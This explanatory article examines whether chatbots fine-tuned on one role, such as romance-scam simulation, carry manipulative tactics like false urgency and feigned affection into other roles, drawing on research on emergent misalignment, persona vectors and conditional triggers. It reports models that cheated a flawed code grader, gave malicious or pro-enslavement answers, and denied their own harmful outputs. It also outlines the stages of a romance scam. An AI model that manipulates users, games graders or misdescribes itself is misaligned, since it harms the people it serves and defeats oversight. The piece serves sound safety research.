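# Whether chatbots carry deceptive or flirtatious tactics from one role into others

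## What it would mean for a tactic to carry over

Developers usually adapt a chatbot to a role, such as companion, sales agent, tutor or customer-service clerk, by training a general-purpose model further on conversations from that role. The model can learn ways of influencing people from those conversations, as well as facts and manners, and someone may later use the same trained model for other work. Researchers who study transfer ask whether the model uses a tactic such as flattery, false urgency or feigned affection only in the role it was trained for, or also with other people, on other subjects and in other jobs.

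Suppose a developer trains a model on transcripts of romance scams, perhaps to build a simulator for fraud investigators, and a bank later uses the same model on its help desk. The bank is hypothetical, but a similar simulator has been built. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), which describes a system for combating messaging scams, adapted the open model GPT-J to scam-like conversations to create ScamGPT-J, a model meant to mimic scammers.

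### How a model acquires a role

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. In the first phase, pre-training, developers have it predict huge amounts of text from books, code, news and forum posts. Predicting dialogue well requires some grasp of how different people talk, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives this as the reason such models can play different characters. Post-training then makes the helpful assistant the character the model usually plays.

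Fine-tuning on examples continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of prompts and replies. It adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make replies like those in the set more probable. For the scam model, the victim's message is the prompt and the scammer's answer is the reply to imitate, and the training doesn't score whether the victim paid.

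In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. The model can therefore learn behaviour that nobody wrote down or wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality option in ChatGPT also favoured replies that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and such mentions became more common.

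Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that requires less computation. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices that act alongside them. These matrices affect every conversation while they are attached, so LoRA does not confine the new behaviour to particular conversations.

A system prompt is text that the operator places before each conversation to set the context, style and rules. It can be as short as "You are a helpful assistant" or as long as two pages of bank policy. The scam simulator and the help desk could run on the same model, with identical parameters, and differ only in this text.

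Experiments on transfer produce far more replies than people can read, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a second language model with instructions on what to look for, to score them. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, had a judge sort replies into those that showed a trait, those that did not and those that made no sense. The share in the first group is the tested model's rate for that trait. If the judge consistently misjudges some replies, the rate will be wrong too, which is why they checked part of their results with a different judge.

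### What the scam chats could teach

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with insiders and victims to describe three stages of a romance scam: Hook, Line and Sinker. Operators open with a "wrong number" text or a dating profile, gather details about the target's job, family background and investment experience, and drop anyone who has little money or too many doubts. They then message the target daily for weeks, mirroring the target's interests and values and confiding an invented past. Finally, senior staff bring the target to a fake investment platform, allow some small withdrawals to build confidence, press for larger and more urgent deposits, and invent fees when the target tries to take money out.

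A model could learn several things from such material. The most superficial is a style of endearments, emojis and short, warm messages. A model that carried only this style over to a bank's help desk would call a customer "dear" while giving correct instructions for blocking a lost card, which would embarrass the bank but not harm the customer.

A tactic is a way of influencing a person that can be repeated in different conversations. *PreScam* (2026), a dataset of 11,573 scam conversations in 20 categories, relies on this when it labels the scammer's psychological moves turn by turn. A bank's chatbot would be using one such tactic, false urgency, if it told a customer that a savings rate expires tonight when it has no expiry date.

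If the model had learned the goal of getting money out of people, it would keep steering the conversation toward payment even as its tactics changed. If a customer ignored the deadline, the model would try sympathy, then a story about another customer who did well. It might also triage customers as the scammers did, giving attentive service to those with large balances and curt answers to those with small ones.

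If a model carried over the character of someone who exploits people, that character would show even where there was no money to gain. The model might hide the bank's error from a customer, or advise another customer on how to cheat a sister out of an inheritance.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts, so a person can write formally at work and casually with friends while keeping the same persona. A help-desk chatbot that has stopped saying "dear" may therefore still have the scammer's values. Researchers also use the word "persona" loosely. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) observes that they use it interchangeably with "trait", "character" and "role", and Mukherjee and colleagues apply it to any consistent pattern with a short description, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic".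 A reported change of persona can thus mean only that one kind of answer has become more frequent. If the bank chatbot gives a single false deadline, that could equally reflect a learned tactic, a goal or a character.

### Ability and disposition

A model that can write a convincing false deadline won't necessarily write one unasked. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish a capability, such as being able to write the deadline, from a propensity, which is a systematic tendency to behave in some way. For example, they say a system with strong communication skills but a low tendency to manipulate will be less likely to succeed at persuasion. The law firm BCLP reports in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the code also lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk.

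The two call for different mathematics. More capability never hurts on a task, so the usual model of test performance has the chance of success rise steadily with ability. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, a sets how steeply success falls at the limits, and A scales the peak to 1. Urgency at a bank fits this shape. A model with no tendency to urgency would fail a customer whose card details have just leaked and who needs to hear "block the card now", while a customer comparing mortgages needs no pressure. The formula has not yet been tested on manipulation, however, since the four tendencies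 in the study were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and answering beyond one's knowledge.

The distinction matters for the help desk because a model can probably build trust the way scammers do before any scam training. Gressel and colleagues got commercial models to do this effectively with instructions and supporting software, without fine-tuning. Their result is evidence of what such models can do on request, but it reveals little about what they do by default. Training on scam transcripts may improve the skill somewhat, but the larger worry is that it changes how the model behaves by default.

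*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows a default moving in this way, though with harmful requests rather than scams. A small model, Qwen3-4B, accepted none of the requests without a system prompt and 76.1% when a malicious prompt told it to accept. After fine-tuning on examples of acceptance, it accepted all of them without a system prompt. When a safety prompt told it to refuse, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. If tactics behave similarly, a bank could reduce but not eliminate manipulation by using the system prompt to tell its chatbot to be honest.

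### Four distances

"Carrying over" can refer to a very short step or a very long one.

A tactic carries over the shortest distance when a model that learned it from scam transcripts uses it on a new victim of the same scam. This is ordinary learning, since fine-tuning is supposed to produce a scam simulator that can handle new conversations rather than only repeat its transcripts.

The next step away from the original role is a new kind of scam. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) simulates ten types of fraud, including online romance, fake investments, fake police officers and fake e-commerce customer service. False urgency suits most of these, and it would be unsurprising if a model trained on romance fraud used it while playing a fake police officer, since the task is still to deceive. Distance between roles also has more than one dimension. Fake customer service is close to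 a real help desk in wording, but as far from it in purpose as romance fraud is.

At the third distance, the user asks for something unrelated to a scam, such as a recipe or an opinion on an essay. Researchers call subjects covered by the fine-tuning data "in-domain" and all others "out-of-domain." For instance, Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe medical advice and found that the models gave more unsafe answers to do-it-yourself questions as well as medical ones.

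The help desk is an example of the fourth distance, a different job with a different system prompt. The subject, user and purpose all change, and so do the written instructions, which may forbid the tactic. It is disputed whether a behaviour persists through all these changes, and even the results on the system prompt alone are mixed.

Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts, and tested each under its own prompt and under others. They scored narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. Behaviours learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while some of those learned under more unusual prompts did not spread. The best predictor of narrowness they found was how far the training prompt moved the model's internal activations from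 their state with no system prompt. Behaviours tended to be narrower when this distance was greater, with average correlations of 0.72 in one base model and 0.59 in the other. They suggest using the distance to judge which prompts will better confine a behaviour, but warn against using it to calculate how far a given behaviour will spread.

The finding suggests that the way the developer framed the scam chats affects whether the tactics carry over to the bank's help desk. Training under a detailed prompt for a lovelorn businesswoman should confine the tactics to that role better than training under a generic assistant prompt. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment tested four other behaviours (mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and exploiting flawed tests of computer code) and changed the prompt while keeping the task the same. Mukherjee and colleagues changed the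 subject matter, whereas moving from scam chats to the help desk changes both the prompt and the subject matter.

The goblins are a case from a working product. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more frequent there, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. The habit may have spread partly from one model to another, because developers reuse a model's outputs as training data for later ones. The case shows a verbal tic carrying over from one system prompt to another, but it doesn't show whether tactics carry over too.

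### Three hypotheses

One possibility is that a model uses the tactic only when it sees cues like those in the conversations where it learned it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on recipes that contained poison only when the dish contained fish. With a fifth of the recipes poisoned, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to a user bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip. On this view, the help-desk chatbot behaves well until a customer sounds like a romance-scam victim, perhaps by mentioning a divorce or an evening spent alone.

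Another possibility is that the tactic is a skill, which the model uses wherever it helps it earn reward. An opportunity would then trigger it, such as a customer wavering over a loan that the bank wants to sell, whatever the wording. Reinforcement learning is a more likely source of such a skill than imitation of transcripts, which doesn't reward the model for getting a result. At most, the model could infer that pressure works from chats in which customers are pressured before paying. Zhao and colleagues provide suggestive evidence. They trained a model on programming problems, using a grader it could fool to assign rewards, and it learned to cheat on 49.8% of answers under the training prompt. Under a prompt that explicitly prohibited cheating, the rate was 53.6%. The effect of the reward evidently persisted when the instructions changed, but the model was still doing the same kind of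 programming task, so a habit tied to programming cues would also explain the result.

The third hypothesis is that a tactic carries over because training has changed the assistant's character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that training on a reply makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. A person who feigns love for money is probably dishonest in other matters, so a model trained on such a person's messages should become more dishonest elsewhere too. They cite emergent misalignment as evidence, where training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour, though they are unsure how complete their account is. Their account also implies that this effect should be weaker if the training prompt openly asks for a simulated scammer, because the messages then fit an obedient actor better than a crook.

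The hypotheses are easiest to tell apart by what the help desk would do with particular customers.

| The customer | Local habit | Skill used where it pays | Changed character |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks for opening hours | ordinary answer | ordinary answer | usually ordinary, now and then a pointless lie |
| wavers over a loan | ordinary answer | false deadline | false deadline, or silence about fees |
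| mentions living alone since a divorce | endearments, then talk of investing | affection, if a sale could follow | affection used as leverage |
| asks how to split an inheritance with a sister | ordinary answer | ordinary answer | advice to conceal assets |

Transfer to a distant setting would not by itself establish the third hypothesis. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters picked up those characters' quirks, including arbitrary ones such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. It is hard to name a type of person who would have such a quirk, so some behaviours seem to pass from a character to the assistant one at a time, rather than as part of a coherent personality.

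The first and third hypotheses can also both be true of one model. Dubiński and colleagues used talk of fishing to draw out harmful answers that had nothing to do with recipes and were often worse than anything in the training data. They describe "conditional personas," in which a narrow cue brings out a broad range of behavior. A bank could test its help-desk chatbot with questions about opening hours and loans and find nothing wrong, yet a customer who mentioned a divorce might still trigger the scammer persona.

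## How training on one role changes a model's character

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training makes a language model act mainly as a helpful assistant but doesn't erase the other characters it learned in pre-training, and fine-tuning can make it act as one of those instead. Fine-tuning on scam messages could make it act more like a con artist, because a con artist would write such messages often and a helpful assistant rarely would.

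Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* why training would strengthen a whole character instead of teaching one isolated misdeed. The model already contains a character that makes all the bad examples more probable, so strengthening that character reduces the training error. This also strengthens the character's other habits, which then appear when someone asks about recipes or savings accounts.

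A simple formula captures the idea. It treats a reply as a mixture of what different characters c would write, each with a weight w:

P(reply | prompt) = Σ_c w_c(prompt) · P(reply | c, prompt)

By Bayes' rule, each training example multiplies a character's weight by the probability that this character would have written it, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the con artist starts at 1% and the helpful assistant at 99%, and the con artist is ten times as likely to write a typical scam message. After two such messages the characters have about equal weight, and after a third the con artist is at 91%. These numbers are invented, and real training shifts the weights more slowly, but the example shows how a narrow set of examples could have a broad effect. The weights also depend on the prompt, so a character can have a high weight in some conversations and almost none in others.

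Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that the account does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it can explain all of the model's behaviour.

### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known evidence comes from programming. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for coding help. The users' messages did not mention security, and each reply was code with a security hole and no comment. On new coding tasks, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected from its training.

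The researchers also asked the model eight questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 100. Surprisingly, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology, some asserted that AI should enslave humans, and some gave illegal advice. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

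These rates depend heavily on the questions. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee objected that misalignment dropped on a second set of questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, to around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. The researchers responded with much higher rates for GPT-4.1 on the same questions, and argued that the existence of the effect mattered more than its exact size. The size would also matter to a bank deciding whether to reuse a model.

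Betley and colleagues trained comparison models to find the cause of the broad misalignment. A model trained on secure code written for the same kind of request showed no similar effect, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Another model, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but did not turn malicious when users asked harmless questions. The most informative comparison kept the insecure code but changed the request, so that the user asked for code with security holes, for instance for teaching purposes. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned.

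Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its replies. A programmer who slips a security hole into a beginner's code is careless or hostile, but a teacher who writes the same code on request is neither. The referee proposed an explanation that doesn't involve intent, in which a stated educational purpose may be a strong, harmless cue that overrides the generalisation. The researchers replied with later experiments on bad advice, which show that the effect is common but not which explanation is right. An experiment could test this by having users openly request insecure code to harm a third person, so that the request is still explicit but the intent is bad.

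Emergent misalignment does not seem to require ill intent in the training data, however. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a dataset in which the assistant professes unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes don't deceive or harm anyone, yet training on such data also produces emergent misalignment. A defender of the persona account can reply that odd tastes go with odd characters in the text that models learn from. That may be true, but an account that can explain both results is hard to refute.

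The insecure-code result is better evidence for a general turn to malice than for the transfer of a purposeful tactic, such as a scammer's false deadline. In the review file, the researchers describe the harmful answers as diffuse and not directed at any goal. For example, an assistant gains nothing by telling a bored user to do something dangerous. However, the models were more willing to deceive, and they did worse on Machiavelli, a benchmark of ethical violations in social situations.

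### Apparent intent in scam data

In both raw scam transcripts and the insecure-code data, someone writes in good faith and the reply exploits their trust, which seems to be the similarity that matters most. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers similarly describe the datasets then known to cause emergent misalignment as innocuous requests paired with harmful responses or, for one set of number sequences, responses with bad associations. The intent is also easier to recognize in a scam. Noticing a security hole takes some programming knowledge, but a stranger who invents a sick mother to get a money transfer leaves little room for an innocent explanation.

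The comparison with requested insecure code suggests that deception would spread less to other roles if the training prompt openly asked the model to simulate a scammer. However, the two cases differ in who knows about the deception. A student who asks for flawed code knows it will be flawed, but the target of a simulated scam does not know about the deception, even if the developer does. The model would be learning to deceive one person at another's request, which is also what a bank would be asking for if it wanted its chatbot to push a poor loan. A model that learns to be an obedient actor could therefore be safer for most customers than one that learns to be a crook, but still be a danger to customers the bank wants to mislead.

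Conversations with similar wording can also differ in apparent intent. "I couldn't stop thinking about you today" can come from a companion app whose user has asked for romance, or from someone preparing to ask for money. If intent drives the change in a model's character, training on the second use should carry over into other roles more than training on the first.

### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

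Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the effect extends beyond code. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, then fine-tuned separate models on each kind. Models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned whichever field the answers came from, while models trained on correct answers did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, it began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

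Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because models trained on absurd advice more often gave satirical answers, which the judge counted as incoherent. Still, a scam dataset could be risky even if the scams in it were subtle.

The researchers also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong advice or insecure code. The model received only scores for its own answers, with no bad examples to imitate, and still became misaligned. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes named a character other than ChatGPT, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona. This is consistent with a change of character, but a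 model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

More direct evidence comes from GPT-4o's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many components, ideally one for each recognisable pattern. They compared the activity of 2.1 million components before and after fine-tuning the model on bad data, and picked 1,000 whose activity had risen strongly. They then tested which of these could change the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of a component's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes.

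The first of the ten components with the strongest effects is one the researchers call the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment, almost completely in the insecure-code model but less so in the one trained on bad legal advice. Steering therefore shows that the component has a causal effect. But OpenAI notes that when steering was strong enough to cause misalignment, answers sometimes became incoherent or broke off.

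To interpret the component, the researchers looked for the passages in ordinary text that activated it most. These were mainly quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a wartime airman laughing about attacks on civilians and a man advertising a four-step "system" for seducing any woman he meets. The second quotation resembles the opening of a romance scam, so scam transcripts could plausibly strengthen the same component. But one passage is weak evidence, and none of the training sets consisted of scam conversations.

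The evidence points to other components besides the toxic persona. Several of the strong ones concern sarcasm and satire, and each affects behaviour differently. Pushing GPT-4o toward the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while pushing it toward a satire component did. The insecure-code model differed most from the others. It talked more about control and violating privacy, whereas the models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. A model trained on scams might therefore have its own pattern of misbehaviour, which tests designed for insecure code could miss.

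The toxic persona component may give an earlier warning than such tests. When the researchers mixed good and bad data, its activity rose with as little as 5% bad examples, while measured misalignment was still 0%. The share of bad examples needed for visible misalignment ranged from 25% to 75%, depending on the field.

### Persona vectors and sycophancy

A persona vector is a simpler way to find a direction for a trait. One collects replies that show the trait and replies that do not, records the activations h at some layer of the network, and subtracts one average from the other:

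v = mean(h | replies with the trait) − mean(h | replies without it)

Steering then replaces each activation h with h + αv, where a positive α pushes toward the trait and a negative α pushes away from it. Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced the term, built an automatic procedure that generates contrasting replies from a description of a trait and filters them. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues used such vectors to monitor and alter traits, including sycophancy, and showed that the sycophancy vector causally controls the behaviour. Li and colleagues add that Chen and colleagues also found broad persona shifts after narrow fine-tuning, which could explain emergent misalignment.

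The trait description determines what a persona vector captures. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts these vectors, defines sycophancy as putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement. A vector built from that description mixes flattery with agreement, though a salesman may use one without the other.

Kelkar and colleagues asked whether the vector for a general role could do the same work. They took their roles from the library released with *The Assistant Axis*, which also identifies a direction that tracks how strongly a model expresses its default assistant character. Each role vector is the difference between the model's activations when it plays the role and when it answers as itself. The researchers tested the vectors on 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model must choose between two answers. They measured the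 change in

log P(answer that agrees with the user) − log P(other answer)

and compared it with the effect of a vector built specifically from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. On average, the Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate vectors achieved 68% of that vector's reduction in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. None of them had been extracted from data about sycophancy.

This supports the view that a role brings other traits with it, as the persona account requires. But pushing Gemma the other way, toward Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator, did not reliably make it more sycophantic, so a role's name is a poor guide to which traits come with it. A "scammer" direction, for example, might not contain flattery and false urgency, even though human scammers use both. In Qwen, random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy on average, so part of the effect there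 may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

### Lost safety training

A more mundane explanation is that bad examples weaken the safety training added after pre-training. The referee who questioned the size of the effect also favoured this view. Earlier research found that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses a request, so narrow training might weaken refusal everywhere.

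Betley and colleagues found that the insecure-code models, by contrast, usually still refused explicitly harmful requests while giving malicious answers to harmless ones. The model trained to stop refusing showed the opposite pattern. The researchers also fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pre-trained, so it had no safety training to lose, and it too became misaligned. This second result is harder to interpret because the model answered everything with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a web-programming task, which made the test similar to the training data.

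Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by using a version of GPT-4o that could hold a conversation but had never learned to refuse. Training on wrong advice misaligned this version about as much as it misaligned the ordinary one. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, however, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it. Losing safety training therefore cannot be the main cause of the misalignment, although having it may slow the change when a model learns from rewards.

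### Closeness to the training data

Another rival explanation is that the model adopts the bad role only when a prompt resembles its training examples. This would explain why most models misbehave in only a fraction of their answers. It also fits Betley and colleagues' finding that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in the format of Python code.

Li and colleagues measured resemblance before any bad training took place. They ran 822 real user prompts through the original model and computed how far each one's activations lay from the average of the training prompts:

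distance = 1 − cos(h_prompt, h_training average)

A judge scored how harmful the fine-tuned models' answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts farther from the training data tended to get less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The original models showed almost no such pattern (−0.07). The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out variation, so distance probably predicts the harmfulness of a single answer less well.

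The same harmful content consistently caused more misalignment when written as advice than as code. This held both for bad medical advice rewritten as code and for insecure code rewritten as advice, with the code versions on average 52.5% less effective. Scam transcripts are conversations, like help-desk chats, so on this evidence tactics learned from them should carry over to a help desk more readily than the effects of training on insecure code. Customers asking about investments would be at greater risk than those asking about opening hours.

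Li and colleagues go further and argue that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. When they told ordinary models to act evil, the harm in the answers had almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08). But the models differed widely. The correlation was −0.66 in one, much like that of its fine-tuned counterpart, and +0.69 in another. An instruction to be evil may also poorly approximate a character that training has made only somewhat more likely. In the mixture formula, a character's weight can depend on the prompt, so a con artist with the most weight in conversations about money would produce the same slope.

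Another of their results is harder to reconcile with a single misaligned persona shared across models. The direction associated with misalignment was similar in models trained on medical and on financial advice, but the direction in a model trained on insecure code was almost unrelated to these. In one medical-advice model, removing the model's own direction cut the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. A bank that tried to remove scam habits from its model using a direction found in another model could make the problem worse.

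Adding a random, meaningless fragment of text to the end of a question greatly changed how harmful the answers were, and distance could not predict these changes.

### Collapse of the ability to keep characters apart

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning can also damage the mechanisms a model uses to play characters. On this view, a misaligned model has lost some of its ability to keep any character distinct and consistent, whether or not a darker character has also become more prominent.

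They asked models to answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral views in the role of 100 different people, one of them a tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora. Each model answered every item ten times per role, on a scale from 0 to 5. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19% originally and against 48% after training on secure code. To measure consistency, the researchers used

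R = 1 / σ̄

where σ̄ is the average standard deviation when the same role answers the same question repeatedly. Across four model families R fell by 75% after insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after secure code. Most of the lost consistency is thus a side effect of fine-tuning on code, whatever its quality. The average ratings of different roles meanwhile moved further apart, which looks at first like sharper distinction between them. Costa and Vicente attribute it to the loss of middling answers.

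A general loss of ability does not explain the change. The models did about as well as before on a knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple lookup task that required the same kind of short answer. The researchers also asked the original models to play toxic characters, who gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most insecure-code models, answering as themselves, rated nearly everything high. If training had simply made the models act like one of those toxic characters, the two sets of ratings should have been more alike.

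Evidence from models' internal activations is weaker. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for 1,000 roles varied along fewer dimensions after training on insecure code. The change was clearest in the final layer, where the measure of dimensionality was 10.5% below the original. Each condition had only one training run. Fine-tuning also made the model much less coherent even when the code was secure, so it is hard to tell whether the harmful content or the training procedure caused the damage.

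Collapse and selection can occur together, but they suggest different risks for a help desk. A model that cannot hold a character steady would be bad at a romance scam, which depends on keeping up an invented past for weeks. It might give a customer an abrupt, extreme answer and contradict itself a minute later. A model that had taken on the stable character of a con artist would be harder to notice and probably more dangerous.

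### Whether misaligned models describe themselves as misaligned

If fine-tuning gave a model one coherent character, the model's descriptions of itself should match that character. Early results suggested that they do. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 before training to 0.67 after training on misaligned trivia answers.

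Weckauff and colleagues found that whether a model trained on harmful data describes itself as misaligned depends on the dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system, and asked which one it resembled. Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports recommendations chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, but they also gave harmful answers. When the researchers took the most harmful of ten answers to each question, that answer was harmful for 65% of questions with the insecure code model, 97% with the security model and 92% with the legal model.

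The same split appeared when the models had to pick out their own answers. The insecure-code model recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its most harmful ones, while the model trained on risky financial advice recognised 99% of its most harmful answers. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some data strengthens harmful behaviour without much changing the traits behind self-description. A preliminary analysis of activations supports this suggestion, since the directions for harmful behaviour and for those traits were nearly at right angles in every model.

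A model trained on scam data might consistently play a con artist. Con artists claim to be honest, so such a model would also choose the aligned description and disown its worst messages. A questionnaire cannot distinguish that model from one whose view of itself never changed, or from one that really is harmless. The bank would learn more by testing how its chatbot treats a lonely customer with savings than by asking the chatbot whether it can be trusted.

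## Measuring how far a behaviour carries

A bank can test its chatbot on only some of the subjects that customers raise, so it would help if the rate of a behaviour in one subject predicted the rate in another. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, in fine-tuned models, the two rates have a nearly linear relationship for many pairs of subjects when plotted on a suitable scale.

The researchers used five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3, OLMo 3, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture from the others. They trained some copies to give unsafe advice and others to be sycophantic. In one unsafe example, the assistant tells a beginner skateboarder to start with stair sets, "the bigger the better", and to skip the protective gear. In one sycophantic example, the assistant agrees with a user who believes that the right answer to a competitor's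 legal threat is to send over all of the company's confidential information.

| Behaviour | Training subject | Further subjects in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | medicine or extreme sports | cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself, social advice |
| Sycophancy | law or medicine | finance, security, sports |

Each copy learned from only one subject, so questions about the other subject it could have learned from served as a further test. A copy trained on bad medical advice, for example, also answered questions about extreme sports.

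The researchers made many versions of each model. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, by a factor of up to a million. For the largest model, they also varied the amount of data and the number of passes through it. Some versions learned the behaviour thoroughly and others hardly at all. The researchers compared how often each version showed the behaviour in the subject it was trained on with how often it did so in other subjects, leaving out any subject in which a quarter or more of its answers made no sense.

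### The line between two rates

Percentages are awkward to compare near the ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 60% is modest, while a rise from 89% to 99% removes nearly every exception. The probit function corrects for this by stretching the ends. It converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 98% becomes 2.05. On this scale the relation is

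probit(out-of-domain rate) = a + b × probit(in-domain rate)

The intercept a sets the out-of-domain rate for a model whose in-domain rate is 50%. The slope b determines how fast the out-of-domain rate rises with the in-domain rate. Rates of 0% and 100% have no finite probit, so when k of n answers show the behaviour, the researchers use (k + 0.5)/(n + 1) as the rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is −0.5 and b is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to 80% of medical questions then has an out-of-domain probit of −0.5 + 0.6 × 0.84, or almost exactly 0, which means it would give unsafe answers to about 50% of do-it-yourself questions. If lighter training had left the medical rate at 20%, the predicted do-it-yourself rate on the same line would be 16%. The developer would have reduced the transfer only by teaching the model less of the behaviour.

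Mukherjee and colleagues pooled all five models and fitted one line for each pair of subjects. In all 14 pairs of their main analysis, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9). Ten of these pairs concern unsafe advice, and four concern sycophancy learned from legal questions. It is surprising that models from different developers, with different designs, share a line.

A harder test is to fit the line on four models and predict the fifth. The median R² then fell to 0.67 for unsafe advice, while for sycophancy it was 0.94. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the fifth model's own average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours, which is probably more useful to a bank than R². In the example above, a predicted rate of 50% could easily turn out to be 40% or 60%.

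OLMo was the clearest exception. After training on extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. A developer who relied on the shared line would have misjudged OLMo. The method also requires somebody to have already fitted a line by training and testing several models on the same two subjects, and no such line exists for scam chats and bank help desks.

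### Why sycophancy carries further than unsafe advice

For sycophancy, the points lie near y = x, so the two rates are about equal. A model that has learned to agree with 80% of mistaken beliefs about the law will also agree with roughly 80% of mistaken beliefs about finance. Unsafe advice carries over less completely, with slopes mostly well below 1.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily, so that models respond to new subjects as if they had been in the training data. The form of the data may also contribute. In the two examples of sycophancy they print, one legal and one medical, the user gives a first name and states a false belief. If the test questions follow the same pattern, the cue to agree hardly changes from one subject to the next. Unsafe advice has to take a new form in each subject. For example, a model that has learned to dismiss withdrawal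 symptoms must infer that the equivalent in home repair is leaving the power on.

On either explanation, a tactic that needs no knowledge of the subject should carry further than one that does. Agreement and flattery work the same way in a conversation about a lawsuit as in one about a savings account. So does false urgency, but this is an inference, because the researchers tested only agreement and flattery.

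### Training only the late layers

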